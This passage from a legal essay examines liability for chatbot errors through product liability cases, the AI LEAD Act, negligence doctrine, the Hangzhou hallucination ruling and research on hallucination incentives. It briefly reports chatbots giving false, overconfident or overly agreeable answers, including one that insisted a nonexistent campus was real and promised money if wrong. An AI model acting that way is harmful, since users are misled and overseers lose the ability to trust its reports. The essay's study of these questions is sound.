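According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), *Garcia* extended to chatbots an approach from social media cases, in which courts examine how a product functions instead of asking whether software in general is a product. The National Law Review notes that the judge refused in July 2025 to allow an immediate appeal. The case then settled without a final ruling on the question. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories of this kind might give claimants false hope.

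It is uncertain whether this reasoning would help the hiker if she lived in California. The sentence about the mushroom looks like an expression within the app, which *Garcia* excludes from product liability. She could instead challenge the decision to let the assistant declare mushrooms edible without any safeguard. The judge in *Garcia* reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design flaws, and the hiker could make the same argument.

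However, a claimant can redescribe almost any false sentence as a design flaw. The readers in *Winter* could have complained that Putnam published books without a system for checking them. To keep the distinction meaningful, a court could require the claimant to identify a feature that would have prevented a whole class of errors, such as a block on declaring wild mushrooms safe. A complaint that the model should have written a different sentence would not be enough.

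Later cases have not settled the matter. In February, a California Superior Court judge issued a procedural order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), coordinating at least nine lawsuits against OpenAI. The claimants allege, among other things, that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequate safety testing and designed it to be too agreeable. In April, a federal judge refused to pause another wrongful-death case, but the question before him was whether it overlapped too much with a case in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* concludes that courts have not adopted a general theory of when AI is defective.

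Google made the opposing argument in a suit over another suicide. It told a federal court in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims, according to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026). Changing outputs do make an error harder to reproduce, but a company chooses to sell a product whose behaviour varies, and it can test it many times.

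Two lawsuits against OpenAI in California come closer to the mushroom example:

- A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often combined with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports the claim).
- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. She died earlier in 2026, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* recounts.

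These claims depend much more on the content of particular answers than *Garcia* did. A court might have to decide whether dangerous medical advice is expression or the result of a design that let a chatbot give it.

### What the AI LEAD Act would change

Congress could decide by statute whether an AI system is a product. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would define every AI system it covers as a product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes the bill as creating a federal right to bring product liability claims. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as only introduced, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it since.

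Under the bill, a claimant could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The last claim would succeed even if the developer had taken all possible care. To prove careless design, a claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. The hiker could propose the block on declaring mushrooms safe as her alternative. She would not need one if the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable".

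The bill is much broader than the EU directive because its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so the airline passenger and the councillor could try to bring product claims. The voter would still struggle unless a court treated her missed vote as one of the listed harms. Wolf River might have no claim, because although some section headings refer to harm to businesses, the list of people who may sue includes individuals and government lawyers but not companies.

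The bill's coverage of reputational injury creates a constitutional problem. Under *Gertz*, states cannot hold a publisher liable for defamation without fault when it falsely accuses a private person on a matter of public concern, and under *Sullivan*, officials must prove actual malice. If AI output is protected speech, Congress probably could not avoid these rules by calling a false accusation a product defect. The bill states that it would set product liability rules "without implicating expressive speech", but a court could not tell from that phrase how to separate an accusation from the software that generated it.

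The bill would also generally protect a business from liability if it used a chatbot as the developer intended, unless the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. Developers could not use contracts to limit their own liability unreasonably. These rules would help the dentist with a rented chatbot, but they could give her less reason to keep its price list up to date.

Representative Lori Trahan proposed a newer bill, the CLAIM Act, to remove some of the obstacles third parties face when they sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

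### What safety regulation can do before anyone is hurt

Compensation comes too late for someone who has died, and it depends on a victim or her family discovering that an AI answer caused the harm. A safety regulator could act before anyone is poisoned. It could require a company to test how often its assistant calls deadly mushrooms edible, both before release and after every major update, and set a maximum rate. If the assistant exceeded that rate, the regulator could order the company to switch off the feature.

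The EU's General Product Safety Regulation already requires makers of consumer products to analyse risks before sale, report serious accidents and recall dangerous goods. But it defines a product as an "item", and it is unclear whether this includes a chatbot used through a website. The AI Act requires systems that it classifies as high-risk to be appropriately accurate, and their makers must state how accurate the systems are. A general assistant that occasionally identifies mushrooms does not normally fall into that class. Software sold to diagnose illness is more likely to, because it can be a medical device.

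Regulators can also require records. If a law requires a product to log its operation and the product cannot do so, the EU directive lets the claimant rely on a presumption that the product is defective. A log would show the hiker's photograph, the model version and the exact answer, even if a later version answers differently. It would also help an honest company by exposing a claimant who had altered a screenshot. But people ask chatbots about their health and other private matters, so a duty to keep every conversation would create a privacy risk.

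Some harms are too small or too widely spread for anyone to sue over. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, use the term "careless speech" for confident answers with subtle errors, missing context or misleading references. They argue that such answers gradually damage shared knowledge and that the law should require providers to reduce them. A court normally sees only the answer that injured a claimant, but a regulator could measure these errors across thousands of answers.

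But a regulator would find it much easier to test for deadly mushrooms than for truth in general. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that removing every hallucination before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of truth to measure against. A mandatory test also covers only the dangers its designers anticipated. If a company's assistant passes a test on mushrooms and then recommends a poisonous berry, the injured person still needs a way to claim compensation.

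## What would reasonable care over accuracy require?

Negligence law can compensate people whom product liability does not cover, such as the airline passenger who lost only money, but the claimant has to show that the company was careless. The woman who breathed in chlorine gas after following a chatbot's advice could also sue for negligence. She would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached this duty, and that the breach caused her loss.

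Nobody would dispute that the company owed her a duty of care if its delivery van had run her over, but that duty is much less certain when the company harmed her with words.

### Why courts are more lenient about careless words

In 1958 the London advertising agency Hedley Byrne was booking advertisements for a client, Easipower, and wanted to know whether Easipower could pay. The agency's bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller, which answered that Easipower was good for its ordinary business but added that it gave this information without responsibility. Easipower failed, and the agency lost about £17,000.

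In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), the House of Lords accepted that a careless statement can make the speaker liable for a purely financial loss. The speaker must have taken responsibility for the statement, and the listener must have reasonably relied on it. Hedley Byrne still lost because Heller had expressly disclaimed responsibility.

Lord Reid, one of the judges, reasoned that words should be treated differently from acts because even careful people give opinions on social occasions without the care they would take at work. Words can also reach far more people than a faulty object. A contaminated bottle of ginger beer makes one or two people ill, but thousands of strangers may rely on one wrong figure in a company's accounts. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 that auditors could face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate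 class".

Neither reason applies very well to a chatbot. The company supplies answers as a business rather than in casual conversation, and each answer normally goes to one user. But the same error can recur in thousands of conversations, so the total liability could still be large.

The American Law Institute's second restatement of tort law, an influential summary of American rules, treats physical and financial harm separately. Under section 311, someone who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical injury to a person who reasonably acts on it, or to anyone else the speaker should expect that action to endanger. Section 552, on financial loss, is narrower. It covers people who supply information in the course of business, or with a financial interest, to guide others in business transactions, and it protects only the person or limited group the supplier means to inform.

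The woman with injured lungs fits section 311, and the airline passenger is closer to section 552. The Nevada voter has suffered neither a physical injury nor a financial loss, so neither section helps her.

Henderson and colleagues describe *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), a case in which false information led to a physical attack. School districts in California had given an administrator glowing references, and he sexually assaulted a student at his next school. The state's Supreme Court let the student sue the districts. Readers who sue over false information in books have fared much worse in court, as the mushroom enthusiasts did in *Winter*. Henderson and colleagues call the case law mixed, since some courts have imposed liability for false statements about objective, verifiable facts.

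### Is a chatbot like a book, a stranger or a doctor?

The law professor Jane Bambauer concentrates on duty because a court will dismiss a claim if the company owed no duty, however careless it was. As Margot Kaminski explains in a review for Jotwell, Bambauer expects the result to depend on what judges compare a chatbot to. If they compare it to a book or a stranger, the company will owe little or no duty. If a specialised system gives medical or legal advice, they may compare it to a professional and require more care. Bambauer also suggests a "useful, if strained" comparison with precocious children who wander off, whose parents can be liable for poor supervision. That comparison would lead a court to ask what the developer does to find and fix recurring dangers.

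Bambauer proposes that courts start by treating AI output like Google search results or mass media, according to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Negligent AI Speech*. But in the introduction reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, she warns that existing duty rules could turn out too broad, too narrow, or both.

Her starting point seems too lenient for questions about physical safety. A search result normally has another author the victim can sue, and a book gives every reader the same text. The woman in the test case named the two bottles under her sink and asked whether she could mix them, which is more like asking a pharmacist. But a pharmacist's full duty would be too strict, because a general chatbot cannot see the bottles and has no professional training. It would make more sense to recognise an ordinary duty of care and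 then ask what precautions were reasonable.

The law is also unsettled for human speakers. *Influencer Speech-Torts* (Fowler, Helveston and Robinson, 2025) considers social media influencers whose health advice injures followers. Fowler and her colleagues think influencers would probably meet even the narrowest test for a duty of care, but the law has not established what that duty involves. If an influencer owes her followers a duty, it is hard to see why a company that answers health questions from far more people should not owe one to its users.

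### The campus that did not exist

A Chinese court has set out in some detail what care an AI company owes. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about a college. He was asking for a sibling's application, according to Li (2026) in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the chatbot described a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, it insisted that the campus was real and promised him 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, if it was wrong. After he showed it the college's official admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

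The user sued for 9,999 yuan, and the court ruled for the company in December 2025. Song and Wu (2026) give the fullest account of the court's reasoning in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("China's first tort suit over a generative AI 'hallucination'").

The court first held that the promise of 100,000 yuan did not bind anyone. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise itself or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to communicate an offer and had never indicated that it would accept whatever the chatbot generated. A user also could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise of this kind. This reasoning might not protect an airline that installs a chatbot to tell customers about its own terms.

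The court then classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. It reasoned that there were no workable quality standards, that information is not normally very dangerous, that providers cannot foresee or control each answer well enough, and that strict liability could hold back the industry.

The user's alleged losses were purely financial. He said he had missed the chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts and pursuing his claim. Because nobody had injured him or damaged his property, the court did not treat the loss itself as evidence of a wrong. As in *Hedley Byrne*, he needed something more, and the court looked for a breach of one of three duties:

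- *Illegal content.* A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains that the provider is at fault as soon as the system produces such content.
- *Warnings.* A provider must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong. When important interests are at stake, it must also warn them at the right moment.
- *Accuracy.* A provider must use measures that are standard in the industry, such as retrieval-augmented generation. It has to make a reasonable effort, but does not have to guarantee the result.

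The court found no fault because the company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window, and because it used retrieval. It is unclear whether an invented crime would count as illegal or inaccurate content.

The claim also failed on causation and loss. The user had no evidence that he had missed an application. The court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decision, because he had found the correct information on the college's website.

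According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a provider must normally reach the market's average reliability, but one that offers health care, counselling or emotional companionship needs stronger safeguards. CTILS adds that the ruling leaves open what a company would owe a user who suffered real harm.

The weak point is the reliance on industry practice, because if every company omits the same cheap precaution, the average company is careless too. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the American coast because they had no working radios and missed the weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

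### What an error rate can measure

A court needs a way to tell a careful company from a careless one, and an error rate is an obvious measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests models' factual recall in several economically important fields. Its index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. A model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores zero.

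Late in 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68 percent of its answers correct. Its index score of 46 implies that about 22 percent were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best index score, 54. Since no model got more than 68 percent right, at most about 14 percent of Gemini's answers can have been wrong. Anthropic could therefore claim to have the most knowledgeable model because it had the highest accuracy, while Google could claim that its model was more careful because it gave fewer wrong answers.

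The standard also changes quickly. In the spring of 2026, the best accuracy on the same test was 57 percent. A court should judge a company against what others could achieve when its chatbot gave the answer, not at the time of trial.

Error rates depend heavily on what the questions are about. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that major models failed on 57 percent of financial questions, whereas States United found no errors on common voting questions. If a company advertises one overall accuracy figure, a court can learn almost nothing from it about how well the chatbot answers questions about household chemicals.

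As with the mushroom assistant, the useful figure is the rate of serious errors on the kind of question that harmed the claimant. The court could then ask how far an available precaution would have reduced that rate. This comparison would show what the company could have done, which Walters never showed in his case against OpenAI.

### Why models guess instead of declining to answer

How companies train and grade their models partly determines how often the models make errors, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

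Their argument starts with a model's first training, on a large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays, for example, does not help anyone work out the next person's. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to invent at least 20 percent of the birthdays it gives, even if the text contains no errors.

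Later training could teach the model to admit when it does not know. But most tests of AI models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score from answering is

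$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so guessing below the threshold loses points on average. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 50 percent, three points at 75 percent and nine at 90 percent. Suppose a model's confidence in its answer about a voting deadline is 70 percent. Under ordinary grading, its expected score from answering is 0.7 points, so it answers. With a 90 percent threshold, its expected score from answering is $0.7-0.3\times9=-2$ points, so it does better to decline.

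*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies this rule to commercial systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. A wrong answer loses four points, so answering is worthwhile only above 80 percent confidence. The researchers did not tell the systems about the penalty, because they wanted to measure how the products normally behave.

This research lets claimants allege specifically that a company rewarded its model for guessing when it could have rewarded it for declining to answer. It also weakens the defence that hallucinations are unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise said it didn't know. Few people would pay for such a limited chatbot, but the example shows that companies choose how many errors to accept in exchange for answering more questions.

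A threshold works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and later training can make the two diverge. Kalai and colleagues also consider it impractical to base the penalty on actual harm, because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. A company can still make rough distinctions. If a correct answer about mixing chemicals is worth €1 to the user and a wrong one costs €19 on average, the penalty should be 19 points and the threshold 95 percent. The threshold for a question about a film can be much lower.

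### When is a precaution worth its cost?

In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Nobody was on board to notice the leak and call for help. Hand, the judge from the tugboat case, used the dispute to set out a formula for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). It compares the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of an accident, $P$, multiplied by the loss it would cause, $L$. A person is careless if he omits a precaution when

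$$B<P\times L.$$

The right-hand side should be the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and 0.5 percent, or 5,000, are false. One in 1,000 of those false answers costs a user €2,000, so five users lose €10,000 in total. A filter that halves the errors would prevent €5,000 of that loss. A reasonable company would buy the filter for €4,000 but not for €8,000. Comparing €8,000 with €10,000 would be a mistake, because half of the loss would remain even with the filter.

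Changing the example slightly can change the result:

- *The filter blocks good answers.* If the €4,000 filter also stops 10,000 correct answers worth 20 cents each to users, its full cost is €6,000. The company can then reasonably do without it.
- *The chatbot has few users.* A dentist whose chatbot gives 10,000 answers would prevent only €50 of loss with the same filter. The company that supplies thousands of such chatbots could easily justify buying it.
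- *The errors injure people.* If each of the five costly errors causes an injury worth €200,000, the filter prevents €500,000 of loss and is required at either price.

The formula works badly for the voter because a lost vote has no market price. A court that valued the vote at zero would conclude that no company has to spend anything on getting deadlines right. A legislature could avoid this by requiring specific precautions for election information, such as using official deadlines.

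Judges seldom have reliable numbers for these factors and usually weigh them informally. Even with perfect numbers, negligence law would leave some losses uncompensated. If the filter costs €8,000 and the company reasonably rejects it, the five users bear the full €10,000 loss.

### Does a warning count as care?

A warning is easy to add, so a company that omits one is usually careless. But a warning may not be enough, because the user may ignore it or have no practical way to check the answer.

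Italy's consumer authority has examined such warnings under the law on unfair commercial practices. It investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose chatbot displayed a general notice that answers were "for reference only". GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* notes that this notice was not in Italian. In December 2025 the authority closed the case after DeepSeek promised to make several changes:

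- a permanent Italian notice below the text box, telling users to verify answers
- a further notice inside the conversation when someone asks about legal, medical or financial matters
- an Italian translation of its terms
- technical work to reduce hallucinations, including better training data and access to authoritative sources

The Italian Competition Authority (2026) also accepted commitments from Mistral and from the operator of NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. It closed all three cases without finding a violation, so they do not establish what the law requires, but they suggest that the authority expects a notice to be permanent and in the user's language. The technical commitments matter more for accuracy, and only DeepSeek's case included them.

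Henderson and colleagues doubt that general disclaimers will often protect a company. Many users will dismiss them as boilerplate, and even lawyers have relied on invented cases despite such warnings. The problem may grow as models improve, because each remaining mistake will be more surprising. Companies also weaken their warnings. OpenAI's app store listing advertised "Instant Answers", and Wachter and colleagues found that Microsoft compared Bing's chatbot to a research assistant while telling people to double-check the facts.

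The Hangzhou court gave warnings much more weight. Its judge wrote that people should treat a chatbot as an aid and check its answers against other sources. The courts in Munich and Hamm rejected similar arguments. Much depends on the stakes and on how specific the warning is. "AI can make mistakes" does not address the question asked by the woman with the cleaners. A notice that some cleaning products release poisonous gas when mixed, and that she should read both labels first, might stop her from mixing them.

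A company cannot always rely on a disclaimer as Heller did. In Britain, for example, a business cannot use a notice to exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes.

### Precautions that can backfire

Henderson and colleagues want liability rules to reward specific improvements, but a precaution that sounds safe can fail in a particular design. Restricting a system to quoting existing pages can prevent invented text, but they describe one such system that gave a dangerous answer. Asked what to do during a seizure, it accurately quoted a medical website's list of things *not* to do. Retrieval can also make an invented claim more convincing, because the reader sees a reputable source beside it.

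The law can discourage care. A company that hires people to write and rate model answers can make its chatbot safer, but Henderson and colleagues point out that it may then look more like the answers' author, which would make Section 230 immunity harder to claim. A company that relied only on unpaid ratings from users would have a better claim to immunity and perhaps a worse chatbot. A negligence rule should instead count expert feedback in the company's favour.

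The law professor Nina Brown suggests a claimant could look for failings such as training on data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational content over accuracy, and not testing the system, according to Jotwell. Brown wants to treat these as product defects, but they would work equally well as evidence of carelessness. Kaminski wonders whether the US Supreme Court would accept Brown's approach for defamation, since its recent decisions have emphasised the speaker's state of mind more.

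Judges may find such technical questions difficult, and a ruling that names one technique could soon be out of date. A court can reduce this problem by judging a precaution by its results. The company in Hangzhou used retrieval, but its chatbot still defended its claim that a nonexistent campus was real after the user challenged it. A stricter court might have asked why the chatbot did not check the college's website at that point.

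### Errors too small for a lawsuit

Most of what Wachter and colleagues call careless speech does too little harm to each reader to support a negligence claim. They still consider it more dangerous than obvious hallucinations, because a confident answer that is oversimplified or slightly biased can convince even experts. They compare it to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", speech that is indifferent to the truth rather than meant to hide it. In their view, language models produce true statements only incidentally, because developers train them to give helpful and convincing answers.

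They looked for existing duties to tell the truth in EU law and found few, mostly limited to particular professions, sectors and public bodies. They propose a new duty that would require providers to align their models more closely with reliable sources, draw on a wider range of those sources, and settle difficult choices through open, democratic procedures.

The main difficulty, as with general misinformation laws, is deciding what counts as true. The call for varied sources partly addresses this, but it could also worsen answers to simple factual questions, such as when voter registration closes, for which voters do not need a range of views.

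A narrow duty would therefore be a safer place to start. The law could require a company to measure its AI's errors on questions with an official or well-established answer, publish the results, and correct errors that persist. Much careless speech, including one-sided summaries, would fall outside this duty, but regulators would not have to settle political arguments.

### Who can prove that the company was careless?

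In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who have to prove fault under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. They would also have presumed a link between a company's carelessness and its system's output if the claimant showed that the company had breached a relevant duty of care, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

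The withdrawal probably hurt chatbot users less than it might seem. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule would rarely have applied to it. For systems that are not high-risk, courts could have used the presumption only when proving the link was excessively difficult.

But that difficulty can be real, as the €4,000 filter shows. Suppose a court finds that the company was careless not to buy it. Each of the five users who lost €2,000 must then show that the filter would have stopped the false answer he received. The filter catches only half of all false answers, so the probability that it would have stopped his is 50 percent. English and American courts generally require more than 50 percent, and German courts require still more. All five claims could therefore fail, although the company's carelessness caused about half of the users' combined loss.

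The withdrawn presumption might have helped these users. Another solution is to award each of them half of their loss, similar to how French courts compensate people for a lost chance. The EU's new product liability rules also contain presumptions, but do not cover purely financial losses.

Claimants also need evidence that only the company has. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, argues for keeping fault as the general rule while easing the victim's burden through greater transparency and disclosure of evidence. Wu would not let providers escape liability automatically by blaming the user. Lidsky and Daves, in *Inevitable Errors*, propose requiring AI companies to warn users about hallucinations and to keep search records for a limited time, so that people can prove damage to their reputation. A company that did both would get the lighter liability of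 a distributor, such as a bookshop. This seems too generous, because the company's own software generated the accusation, whereas a bookshop sells what others have written.

Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, advises AI companies to keep logs of incidents and dated versions of their warnings for use in court. The same logs could show that a company had received 40 complaints about a dangerous answer and changed nothing.
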